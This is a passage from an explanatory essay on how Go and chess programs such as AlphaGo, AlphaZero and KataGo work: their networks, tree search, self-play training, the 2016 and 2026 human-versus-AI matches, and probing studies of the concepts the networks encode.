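For softmax, this pushes the score of the expert's move up by one minus its probability and pushes every other score down by its own probability. In the three-move example, if the expert chose the move that the network had given 11%, the pushes are +0.89 for that move, −0.84 for D3 and −0.04 for the third move.

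The network's top choice matched the human move in 57.0% of positions it had not trained on, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system from another group. The pattern-based predictors of 2006 and 2007 managed about 35% on their own test games. With only the stones and the move history as input, the network reached 55.7%, so the hand-coded liberties, captures and ladders together added 1.3 percentage points. The network evidently got most of its predictive power from the raw board. Even so, the hand-coded features could matter, because Silver and colleagues found that small gains in accuracy produced large gains in playing strength.

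Matching human moves is a limited measure of skill, partly because weaker players are harder to predict. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), a KataGo network trained on human games predicted 50% of the moves of 5-dan players but only 46% for 5-kyu players. (Neither figure is directly comparable with AlphaGo's, which comes from other games.)

Human players often don't choose the best move. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) tested 2,000 undecided middle-game positions from games between strong amateurs. The human move matched the move KataGo chose after a search in only 39.5% of them. KataGo's raw network, playing its top-rated move with no search, matched it in 74.0%. A network that copied these amateurs perfectly would therefore play a different move from KataGo's search in about 60% of these positions.

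### When the value network memorised its games

Silver and colleagues also tried training the value network on the human games, using each game's final result as the correct answer for every position in it. The mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and result) fell to 0.19 on the training positions, but never below 0.37 on positions from games the network had not trained on.

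The 30 million positions came from only about 160,000 games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so a network can reduce its training error by recognising a game, perhaps from an unusual arrangement in one corner, and recalling who won. AlphaGo's value network had roughly four million weights, easily enough to store 160,000 wins and losses. This works for every later position in the same game, but in a new game the unusual arrangement is either missing or there by coincidence, in which case it does not indicate who is ahead.

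The team then had the program play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each, so recognising a game no longer helped the network predict its result. The training error rose to 0.226, close to the test error of 0.234.

The shrinking gap is the best evidence that the network had stopped memorising. The improvement in test error from 0.37 to 0.234 is harder to interpret, because the second test used games played by computer, whose results may be easier or harder to predict than those of human games. Even so, a single evaluation by the network approached the accuracy of playing the position out many times with AlphaGo's strongest policy network, and required 15,000 times less computation.

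In Dennett's terms, a network that only recognises games it has already seen has built a table of names and answers, which compresses nothing. One that does equally well on new games must be using regularities that the old and new games share. Comparing its results on the two sets doesn't show which regularities those are, or whether a Go player would recognise them. The regularities need only hold for the kind of game in the test set. A feature that nearly always accompanies a winning position in self-play would lower the test error as well as the real reason for the win would, and would fail only in games where the two didn't occur together.

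### The design of the strongest networks in 2026

For several years KataGo improved mainly by adding layers to the same basic design. The 2019 network had 20 residual blocks, and by January 2022 self-play used one with 60. In 2023 the project switched to a network with 18 larger blocks, each containing smaller blocks. According to KataGo's website, the first such network was about as strong as the 60-block networks but faster.

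In 2026 KataGo moved to transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Version 1.16.5, released in May, included experimental support for training them, but the playing program could not run them until version 1.17.0, released on July 29. In late August the project began switching its self-play to transformers. Its strongest reliably rated network is now a transformer called tf3-b11c768, which, by KataGo's naming convention, has 11 blocks and holds 768 numbers for each point on the board.

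The main operation in a transformer is attention. If $h_i$ is the list of numbers for point $i$, a basic attention step calculates

$$h_i'=h_i+\sum_j a_{ij}\,Vh_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{(Qh_i)\cdot(Kh_j)/\sqrt d}}{\sum_k e^{(Qh_i)\cdot(Kh_k)/\sqrt d}},$$

where training sets the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ is the length of the lists that the dot product compares. The fraction $a_{ij}$ is the share of attention that point $i$ gives to point $j$. It comes from a softmax over all the points, so it depends on what is on the board and has no built-in preference for neighbours. A convolution needs six 3×3 layers to carry information from K10 to D4. Attention can do it in one, provided that training has found weights that give K10 a large share when it matters.

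Chess programmers switched from convolutional networks to transformers before Go programmers did. *Transformer Progress* (2024), by the team behind the chess program Leela Chess Zero, explains that the program's convolutional networks often missed ideas involving squares far apart. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes one of the transformers that replaced them. This transformer has 15 layers and treats each of the 64 squares as a separate item, but it still ends in a policy head and a value head.

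Transformers had played Go before KataGo adopted them. *Adversarial policies in Go* includes games by one that researchers built to test whether it shared the convolutional networks' weaknesses. KataGo's developers describe their transformers as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier models. According to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the new network misreads complicated fights less often and runs at almost the same speed, but AI Sensei sells Go analysis and offers a general impression rather than a measured error rate. The transformers may still improve, since KataGo's developers reported in September that training problems were probably holding them back.

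## How search and self-play train and correct the network

A single pass through the network can badly misjudge a position, for example by giving a high probability to a move that fails two turns later. Go programs catch many such errors by search, which means trying out moves on an internal copy of the board and running the network again on the resulting positions. During training, the network also learns from the search results, which improves the output of a single pass.

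### One simulation

AlphaGo Zero and KataGo grow the same kind of tree as Crazy Stone, but a network replaces the random games and also helps decide which moves to try. For each position $s$ in the tree and each legal move $a$, the program stores the policy head's probability $P(s,a)$, the number of visits so far $N(s,a)$, and the average value $Q(s,a)$ of the positions that those visits reached. One simulation has four steps:

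1. Select. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly picks the move with the highest score, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. When it is the opponent's turn, the program uses the same rule from the opponent's point of view.
2. Expand. It adds the new position to the tree, with zero visits for every legal move.
3. Evaluate. It runs the network once on the new position. The policy head supplies the probabilities of the moves there, and the value head supplies an estimate $v$ of who will win. If the game is over, the actual result replaces $v$.
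4. Back up. It goes back along the path to the current position. Every move on the path gains one visit and includes $v$ in its average. The sign of $v$ flips at each step, because a good result for one player is a bad one for the other.

The rule for selecting moves, called PUCT, picks the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where the sum counts the visits to all the moves in that position and $c$ again sets how much to explore. The second term is a bonus for neglected moves, as in the older formula, but it is also proportional to the network's probability, so the search tries the most plausible moves first. Even an implausible move gets a turn eventually, because its bonus slowly grows. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. The highest average would be a less reliable guide, because a move with two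 or three visits can have a high average by luck.

The 2016 version of AlphaGo also played a quick game to the end from the new position and averaged the result with $v$. AlphaGo Zero dropped these playouts and used only the value head.

### A search that overturns the network's first choice

One example is the corner group without its stone at B1, which lives or dies depending on who plays there first. Suppose it is Black's turn, and a half-trained network gives 60% to a large move at Q10, on the other side of the board, 30% to B1 and 10% to F17. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $c=1$, let unvisited moves have a $Q$ of zero, and let every position after B1 have a value of +0.3 for Black.

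| Simulation | Score of Q10 | Score of B1 | Score of F17 | Move selected | Value for Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Q10 (highest probability) | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Q10 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B1 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.17 | B1 | +0.3 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.30 | B1 | +0.3 |
| 11 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.32 | Q10 | −0.6 |

In the first simulation, the value head gives the position after Q10 a value of +0.2 because it fails to detect the danger in the corner. The second simulation goes one move deeper, to White's reply at B1. With a white stone on the key point, the loss is easier to recognise, and the value drops to −0.6. The average for Q10 falls to −0.2, and the search switches to B1. After ten simulations, B1 has eight visits, Q10 has two and F17 has none, so the program would play B1. In the eleventh simulation, the growing bonus sends the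 search back to Q10, which lowers its average further, to −0.33.

The search corrected the network here without any extra knowledge of Go. The same value head supplied every number in the last column, and it only had to be more accurate about the later position than about the earlier one. It often is, because each move removes some uncertainty. But if the value head also misjudged the corner after White's reply and in later positions, the search would average the same mistake many times and still play Q10.

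### Training the network on its own searches

AlphaGo learned from games against itself before 2017, but in a cruder way. After learning to imitate people, its policy network played over a million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). Training made all of its moves in a game more probable if it won and less probable if it lost. The network's win rate against Pachi, an open-source program that used tree search without deep learning, rose from 11% before this stage to 85% after it.

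The weakness of this method is that it judges every move by the result of the whole game. A player makes about 75 moves in a typical game, and if the player wins, training rewards the blunders along with the good moves. The errors average out only over a very large number of games. DeepMind's team also found that the original imitation network worked better than the improved one for suggesting moves to the search. They thought this was because people play a wider variety of promising moves, whereas the improved network concentrated on the one it rated best.

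*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, DeepMind's 2017 paper, describes how AlphaGo Zero creates a training example from each move it plays against itself. The current network plays both sides of a game and runs 1,600 simulations before each move. The program converts the number of visits to each move into probabilities, so the search in the example would give 80% to B1, 20% to Q10 and nothing to F17. It stores these search probabilities, $\pi$, with the position. When the game ends, it adds the result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move in that position won and −1 if that player lost.

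Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $p$ and $v$ are the network's own probabilities and value for the position. The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. The second term measures how far the network's probabilities are from those of the search. In the example it is about 1.07, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.50 if the network gave exactly 80%, 20% and 0%. The last term penalises large weights, which discourages the network from memorising individual positions.

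For the policy head, the gradient is the same as in training on human moves, except that the search probabilities replace the expert's choice. It pushes B1's score up by 0.5, Q10's down by 0.4 and F17's down by 0.1. The network uses the same weights everywhere on the board, so the correction also changes its response to similar corners in other games, and the result of a search can become a pattern the network recognises. The next search in such a position will start with a higher probability for B1 and can use its simulations to explore the moves that follow it.

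AlphaGo Zero needed variety in its self-play games, or it would have kept repeating the same ones. For the first 30 moves of each game, it picked moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited them. It also mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that any legal move had some chance of getting a visit. A newly trained network took over the self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current one.

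Training started from random weights, so the first searches were almost useless. But the rules determine the winner of a finished game, so the value head could learn to judge positions near the end, where little is left undecided. Searches from slightly earlier positions could then use those judgements, and accurate values could spread back towards the opening.

After three hours, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of life and death, influence and territory. It learned ladders, which people learn in their first lessons, surprisingly late. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol, and after three days and 4.9 million games it beat that version by 100 games to 0. In that match, AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's specialised processors on one machine, while its opponent used 48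 across many machines. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within its first 24 hours of training. This agrees with the earlier evidence that predicting strong amateurs and choosing good moves are different skills. "Without human knowledge" is a slight exaggeration. DeepMind gave the program the rules, the tree search, and a type of network that suits a grid. The psychologist Gary Marcus warned at the time that such choices might contain a good deal of implicit knowledge.

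The method required a great deal of computation, and KataGo's designer, David Wu, found ways to reduce it. One addresses a conflict between the two heads. The value head gets only one result per game, so it benefits from many quick games, while the policy head needs long searches to learn from. KataGo runs a long search on a random quarter of its self-play moves and a short one on the rest, and only the long searches train the policy head. Without this technique, training took about 1.37 times as long to reach the same strength. With all of Wu's improvements, KataGo needed 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors to overtake ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that had trained on thousands of them for two weeks.

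AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, applied the same loop to chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go. It beat leading programs in all three, including the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. AlphaZero still needed the rules, because its search has to work out the board after each move. MuZero (2020) learns a substitute. One part of its network turns the position into a list of numbers, another part predicts how a move changes those numbers, and a third part computes move probabilities and a value from them. The search uses only these lists. Training requires only that the predicted moves, values and rewards be right several steps ahead, so the numbers need not describe a board. The program still receives the legal moves in the actual position, but not in the later positions it searches. In Go, MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero, and Dean notes that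 the approach extended to Atari video games.

### How much is pattern recognition and how much is search

The simplest test is to turn the search off and let the raw network play. DeepMind did this with the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the program was rated 5,185 with five seconds of search per move and 3,055 with the raw network alone.

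A gap of 2,130 points would imply that the raw network wins about one game in 200,000. Nobody has measured such a lopsided result directly, and ratings from games between related programs can exaggerate differences, but search clearly makes play much stronger. Still, the raw network, which doesn't look at future positions, had a rating close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 two years earlier, in October 2015.

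KataGo gives a similar picture. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that its raw network plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. At 4,096 visits per move, the same network is superhuman, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the paper. (Extra search also makes KataGo harder to beat with a circular group, though it doesn't remove the weakness.)

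The opposite test keeps the search and removes the network. The Go program Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for each move and was about as strong as a 2-dan amateur, yet it lost 85% of its games to AlphaGo's improved policy network, which used no search. Search with weak evaluation therefore reaches amateur level, a good network without search reaches very strong amateur or professional level, and only the combination plays better than any human.

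Turning these ratings into percentages would be a mistake, because the network and the search depend on each other. AlphaGo Zero's raw network is strong because it was trained on the results of millions of earlier searches, and the search gets all its probabilities and values from the network. Some look-ahead may also happen without search, since a network's layers could follow a sequence of moves internally.

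Move choices suggest a smaller gap between the raw network and the search than the ratings do. In the undecided middle-game positions mentioned earlier, KataGo's raw network picked the same move as its search 74% of the time. Some of the disagreements must be between moves of nearly equal value. But a player makes dozens of decisions in the middle game, and a few serious mistakes are enough to lose to an opponent that searches.

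### Two moves from the 2016 match

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. In the second game, AlphaGo played its 37th move at P10, diagonally next to Lee's white stone at Q11 on the fourth line from the edge. Players call this a shoulder hit and normally use it against a stone on the third line, because pressing down from the fifth line lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the fourth. According to Dean, almost all the commentators agreed that no human would play the move, and Lee took more than 12 minutes to answer it. He lost the game and later said that AlphaGo was surely creative.

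DeepMind's engineers estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance that a human would have played P10. Dean explains that this figure comes from the policy network that imitated human players. It measures how unusual the move was, not how highly AlphaGo's search rated it. A program that always played the move this network rated most likely would not have chosen P10.

The PUCT formula shows how the search could reach such a move. If the search started from the same probability, with $c=1$, the bonus for P10 would be only 0.01 after 10,000 simulations but 0.1 after a million, so a long search would eventually try it. After that, the move could collect more visits only if the positions it led to had high values, which AlphaGo's value network had learned to estimate from self-play rather than from the results of human games. The move was original in that it went against the human examples. It's less clear that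 it won the game, since the professional An Younggil thought highly of Lee's answer and judged that the lead changed hands several times afterwards.

Lee won the fourth game with an equally unlikely move. On move 78 he wedged a white stone between black ones at L11, in the centre, and DeepMind put the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, wrote during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79. The value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at that point, and the estimate collapsed only around move 87. AlphaGo resigned after move 180. Fortune's *korean player beats alphago* (2016) reports that Hassabis told the press the loss would help the team find weaknesses they needed to fix.

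The low probability explains why AlphaGo had not prepared for the move. The search also applies PUCT to the opponent's replies, and a position deep in the tree gets far fewer visits than the current one. If a million simulations included 10,000 visits to the position where Lee could play L11, the bonus for that reply would again be only 0.01, and the search would rarely try it. PUCT makes the search efficient, but it also causes the search to neglect moves to which the network assigns a low probability.

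But once the stone was on the board, AlphaGo could search directly from the new position, and its estimate still stayed too high for another eight moves. The low probability of L11 can't explain that, so the networks must also have misjudged the positions that followed, as when the value head does not detect the dead corner even after White's reply. AlphaGo lost to the wedge, though later analysis found that Black could have refuted it.

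### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul. He had a two-stone handicap in every game, and White received only half a point of compensation. The Go teacher Nate Morse, whom the game designer Frank Lantz interviewed in *go lives*, put the total advantage at about 18 points.

The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, a short item that a language model generated for the Chinese technology site DoNews, is the best available source on the hardware. It lists four RTX 3090 graphics cards with 96 gigabytes of memory in total, a setup that an enthusiast could own. The match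 took place a week before the release of the first KataGo version that could play with a transformer, so the program presumably used a convolutional network.

KataGo won the first game on 17 July, when Shin resigned after 245 moves, as 이 (2026) reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*. Morse said that a strange early move by KataGo had unsettled Shin, who played too defensively and then started a fight in the centre to catch up. In the second game, on 19 July, Shin chose a very long opening sequence that filled a whole corner. He had memorised the correct moves from studying KataGo, and each point settled early left the program less room to recover. During a fierce fight in the middle game, Shin thought for a while that he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours.

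The last game, on 21 July, was much calmer. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) gives Shin a lead of 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning at the start. He avoided large fights, built a strong position from the top side into the centre, and won by 11.5 points. Figures like that 99% need some care, because a value head trained on self-play estimates how often Black would win if both players were as good as the program. Shin had lost the first game with the same two stones.

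PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo and doesn't mention his two-stone handicap in the headline or opening. The summary of 강 (2026), *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, also omits the handicap, although the photo caption includes it. More accurately, as 천 (2026) put it in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, Shin was the first professional to win an official game against KataGo, and he did it with two stones. Amateurs had already beaten KataGo in unofficial games without a handicap, but only by exploiting its weakness with circular groups.

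Even with the handicap, the result surprised many people. Morse estimated that FineArt, a Chinese program, wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals who receive two stones and have one minute per move. If KataGo had the same chance in each game against Shin, it would lose at least two games out of three only about 3% of the time. Shin is better than the average professional and had much more time, so his true odds were probably better, but three games are too few to say how much better. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*, Lee Sedol also recalled losing to a program despite a two-stone handicap, and later barely winning when the program had 20 seconds per move and he had unlimited time.

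Under these conditions, two stones made the best human player roughly competitive with KataGo. The gap might be larger if KataGo played at full strength. Morse said that the organisers had turned down KataGo's handicap mode. This mode draws on training games where one side searches more than the other, and it makes the program play more aggressively against weaker opponents. The organisers may turn it up next year and let KataGo calculate during Shin's turns. The 11.5-point margin doesn't prove that Shin could win without a handicap, because a player who is far ahead can play safely while the other side has to take risks.

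Morse also thought that Shin was better than KataGo at reading, the players' word for working out sequences of moves, but that KataGo was much better at judging the positions at the end of those sequences. This includes judging whether a line that leaves Black 8 points ahead is really better than one that leaves Black 7 ahead. This is one expert's impression of three games, and nobody has measured the two skills separately. But it fits the results with the search turned off, when the network looks at no future positions and still plays at the level of a very strong human.

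## Which human concepts can be read out of the networks

A raw network judges a position in one pass, so any information about eyes, ladders or ko that affects its judgement must be somewhere in the numbers its layers compute. Those numbers are unlabelled, so researchers looking for human concepts in them mostly use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a concept from the numbers.

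### What a probe measures

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the tenth layer of a Go network carries information about ko. She collects many positions and labels each one 1 if it contains a ko and 0 if it doesn't. She then runs the network on every position and records the list of numbers, $h$, that the tenth layer produces. The probe turns this list into a probability,

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

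where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, and the network itself stays fixed. Finally, she tests the probe on positions it was not trained on.

A common score for such tests is the ROC AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the probe gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen position with the concept than to a randomly chosen one without it. For example, if two positions with a ko get 0.9 and 0.4, and three without one get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs. The probe ranks five correctly and fails only on 0.4 against 0.6, so its score is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Accuracy can mislead when a concept is rare. If only 5% of positions contain a ko, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time, but its ROC AUC is 0.5.

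The probe has to be simple because the stones on the board already determine whether there is a ko or whether a group is alive. A powerful classifier could work out the answer from the stones, and its success would reveal nothing about the network. A probe that only computes a weighted sum can't do much of that calculation, so if it succeeds on the tenth layer but fails on the input, the layers in between must have made the concept easier to read. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, illustrate the point with an encrypted image, which contains the same information as the original but is much harder to use.

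### Players' words in two Go networks

Tomlin and colleagues could label eyes, ladders, cuts and walls with their hand-written rules, but not words like "influence" and "sente". They took those labels from the Go Teaching Ladder, a service where volunteers reviewed the games of weaker players. Its archive supplied about 10,000 annotated games. The 9,524 played on a full-sized board contained 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words. The researchers counted a position as an example of ko if the comment on it contained the word "ko".

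Researchers trained probes for the 30 most common Go terms on every layer of two networks. One network had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played at about 1 kyu on an online server. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned through self-play. The scores below come from the best layer for each term.

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
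| Joseki | standard local sequence of moves | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki | opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Influence | long-range effect of stones | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Eye | surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Alive | safe from capture | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Sente | initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Shape | quality of a group's arrangement | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

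The low score for "eye" is weak evidence that the networks barely register eyes, because reviewers rarely mention an eye that both players can see and often discuss things that never happened in the game. When the labels came from rules applied to the board, the average score for eyes, ladders, cuts and walls was 0.96 in the imitation network and 0.98 in the self-play network, compared with averages of 0.68 and 0.70 for the 30 words. Noisy labels probably explain much of that gap.

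A single high score is weak evidence that a network represents the concept the word names, because the probe may be detecting something else that accompanies the word. "Fuseki" means the opening, so a probe could do well by detecting that the board is nearly empty. "Joseki" and "pincer" also come up mostly early in the game. To check for such effects, Tomlin and colleagues trained probes for 60 ordinary words, such as "the", "now" and "hope". The Go terms were significantly easier to predict overall, but "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89 in the two networks, and in the self-play network it scored higher than every Go term except "pincer". They suggest that such words tend to appear alongside particular Go concepts.

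The Go terms were significantly harder to predict from a copy of the imitation network with random weights, so training had made a difference. The kind of training seems to have mattered less, because the scores in the two trained networks had a correlation of 0.97. This could mean that self-play leads to the same concepts as copying people, or that some words are easier to predict from a position, whichever network processes it.

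The patterns defined by rules were easiest to read from early layers, and most of the players' words from middle to late ones, which fits the way a convolutional network builds larger patterns out of smaller ones. Ladders had by far the lowest scores of the four rule-defined patterns, and the imitation network often misplayed them. The ladder label covered only moves that start or continue a ladder, so even a high score would not have shown that a network could predict whether the fleeing stones escape.

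### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Chess is easier to study this way because programmers have already written exact definitions of many of its concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, the journal version of the study quoted above, took some concepts from the hand-written evaluation function of the chess program Stockfish 8. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen. They trained probes on each of the 20 blocks of an AlphaZero chess network, at many points during the network's million training steps. The probes learned from positions in human games, but AlphaZero's own training included no human games.

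Many of these concepts are quantities, such as how safe the king is. For those, the score was

$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum_m (c_m-\hat c_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m-\bar c)^2},$$

where $c_m$ is the true value in position $m$, $\hat c_m$ is the probe's prediction, and $\bar c$ is the average over all test positions. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect prediction gives 1. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, McGrath and colleagues found an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten blocks, from 64,000 training steps onwards. In other words, the probe's squared error was less than a quarter of what guessing the average would produce.

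Many concepts were almost unreadable until about 32,000 steps, 3% of the way through training, and then quickly became readable. McGrath and colleagues also predicted the value head's output from a handful of Stockfish's scores to see how concepts related to AlphaZero's judgement. Material, the total worth of each side's pieces, mattered early on, while king safety and mobility became important only from about 32,000 steps. The relative values of the pieces settled close to textbook values after 128,000 steps.

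The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, studied games between versions from different stages of training before seeing these results. He thought the 16,000-step version had only a crude grasp of material, while the 32,000-step version, which beat it in all 100 games, judged material soundly. He saw king safety as the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps. His assessment agrees well with the probe results, although he was judging the program's play rather than what its network encoded.

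For some concepts, the probes scored near zero in every block, and the worst results mostly involved pawns. A low score may mean that the network doesn't compute the concept, or that it encodes the concept in a way that a weighted sum can't capture. These probes also had a penalty that pushed most of their weights to zero, which makes it harder for them to detect a concept spread over many squares.

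Sometimes the network differs from the human definition for a good reason. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation made its largest errors. In all 12 of those where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish automatically searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation function can ignore an imminent capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the next capture. The network also encoded whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, which requires at least one step of look-ahead.

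Most concepts were about as readable in the tenth block as in any later block, and a few, including threats and material, became harder to read in later blocks. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report a similar drop in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65%. They describe the deeper representations as alien, which may be right, but a network no longer needs to keep a fact about the centre in readable form once it has used that fact to choose a move. Most of the recurring patterns that McGrath and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero's later layers remain unexplained.

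### Whether a network uses what a probe finds

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. For example, a probe could read Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which adjusts for the mix of pieces each side has, from AlphaZero's early blocks but not from the last one. The score also contributed almost nothing to predictions of the value head's output, though it could still have helped with some calculation in between. A probe may also have picked up a different quantity that usually accompanies the concept, such as how empty the board is in the case of "fuseki", the opening phase of a Go game.

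Researchers usually separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it by changing one and leaving the other alone, but this is often impossible on a chessboard. If a queen shields its king from an attacking rook, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, so changing one concept changes another. Researchers can instead alter the network's internal numbers directly. McGrath and colleagues warn that the altered numbers may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive, in which case the output may be meaningless.

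Researchers can also test a network's behaviour. In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. A player's two stones are effectively connected if they share two empty neighbouring cells, because if the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other. Players call this a bridge. Researchers can use a probe to test whether a network encodes bridges, and they can test its behaviour by filling one of the two cells and checking whether the program answers in the other.

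Jessica Forde, Charles Lovering and colleagues combined probes and behavioural tests in a 2022 study of an AlphaZero-style Hex program. They found that concepts appeared in the tree search before the network learned to encode them, as expected if the network learns from its searches. Tomlin and colleagues point out that their Go study, unlike this one, makes no claims about what the networks use. A correct answer to a broken bridge shows that the program can act on the concept of a bridge, but not that the numbers the probe found produced the move.

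Altering those numbers gives more direct evidence. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) represented chess concepts as directions in AlphaZero's internal numbers. Strengthening a concept by pushing the numbers further in its direction improved AlphaZero's moves in puzzles, so the later layers must respond usefully to that direction. But this doesn't prove that the network relies on the concept at its normal strength. Activation patching avoids some of this difficulty by replacing internal numbers with ones the network computed for another position. Researchers have used it to trace how one Go network judges ladders.

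### Patterns that nobody labelled

Probes can only find concepts that someone has thought to label. But David Wu found by accident that a network trained only to predict moves had formed a map resembling territory. KataGo's training includes the owner of each point, but this network's did not. A map of territory would still help it predict moves, because players seldom move inside settled areas.

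Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019) took a more systematic approach in *Explaining AlphaGo*, examining which stones a value network combines when it evaluates a position. They trained networks with nearly the same structure as ELF OpenGo's value network to imitate it while seeing only part of the board, either 13 by 13 or 10 by 10 points. They aimed to find the region that mattered for a particular move, and then the individual stones that worked together with that move.

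Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, tried to list the combinations themselves. They converted KataGo's estimate $p$ of White's winning chance into a score, $v=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero in an even game. Then they removed stones from the board and recorded how the score changed. For a set of stones $S$, the joint effect is

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T),$$

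where $v(T)$ is the score when only the stones in $T$ remain out of those under study. Suppose the score is 0 without two particular white stones, 0.5 with the first alone, 0.3 with the second alone, and 1.5 with both. Their joint effect is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.7, which is the part of the score that neither stone earns on its own. Zhou and colleagues also allowed for effects that appear when any one of several stones is present.

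The number of sets doubles with every extra stone, so Zhou and colleagues studied ten stones at a time, which can be present or absent in 1,024 ways, and left the rest of the board unchanged. More than 90% of the combinations had little effect, and about 100 to 250 were usually enough to approximate all 1,024 scores. These combinations give a shorter description than the full list, so they count as a pattern in Dennett's sense, but the description covers only ten stones in one position. Combinations of many stones also tended not to carry over to other positions, so Zhou and colleagues adjusted the method to favour smaller ones.

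With help from professional players, the researchers then picked out 50 groups of stones that appeared in several combinations and calculated how much each contributed to the score. Some results made sense to the professionals. In one position, adding one white stone to a group made the group less valuable to White, and the players agreed that the stone was a wasted move. Other results puzzled them. In another game, a set of four stones contributed 1.34 in White's favour, enough to raise White's chance of winning an even game from 50% to 79%. Replacing one of the four with a different stone changed the contribution to −1.71, which would instead lower White's chance from 50% to 15%.

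Such cases could be knowledge that human players lack, but they could also be a side effect of the method. Removing stones produces lopsided boards that rarely occur in real games. Zhou and colleagues found that KataGo's scores on these boards were distorted and corrected for this. The correction may be imperfect, and they did not test whether knowing the odd combinations helped anyone play better.

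### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that a network contains useful concepts people don't already have comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero without starting from human labels, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles. They describe this work in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of the 2023 study.

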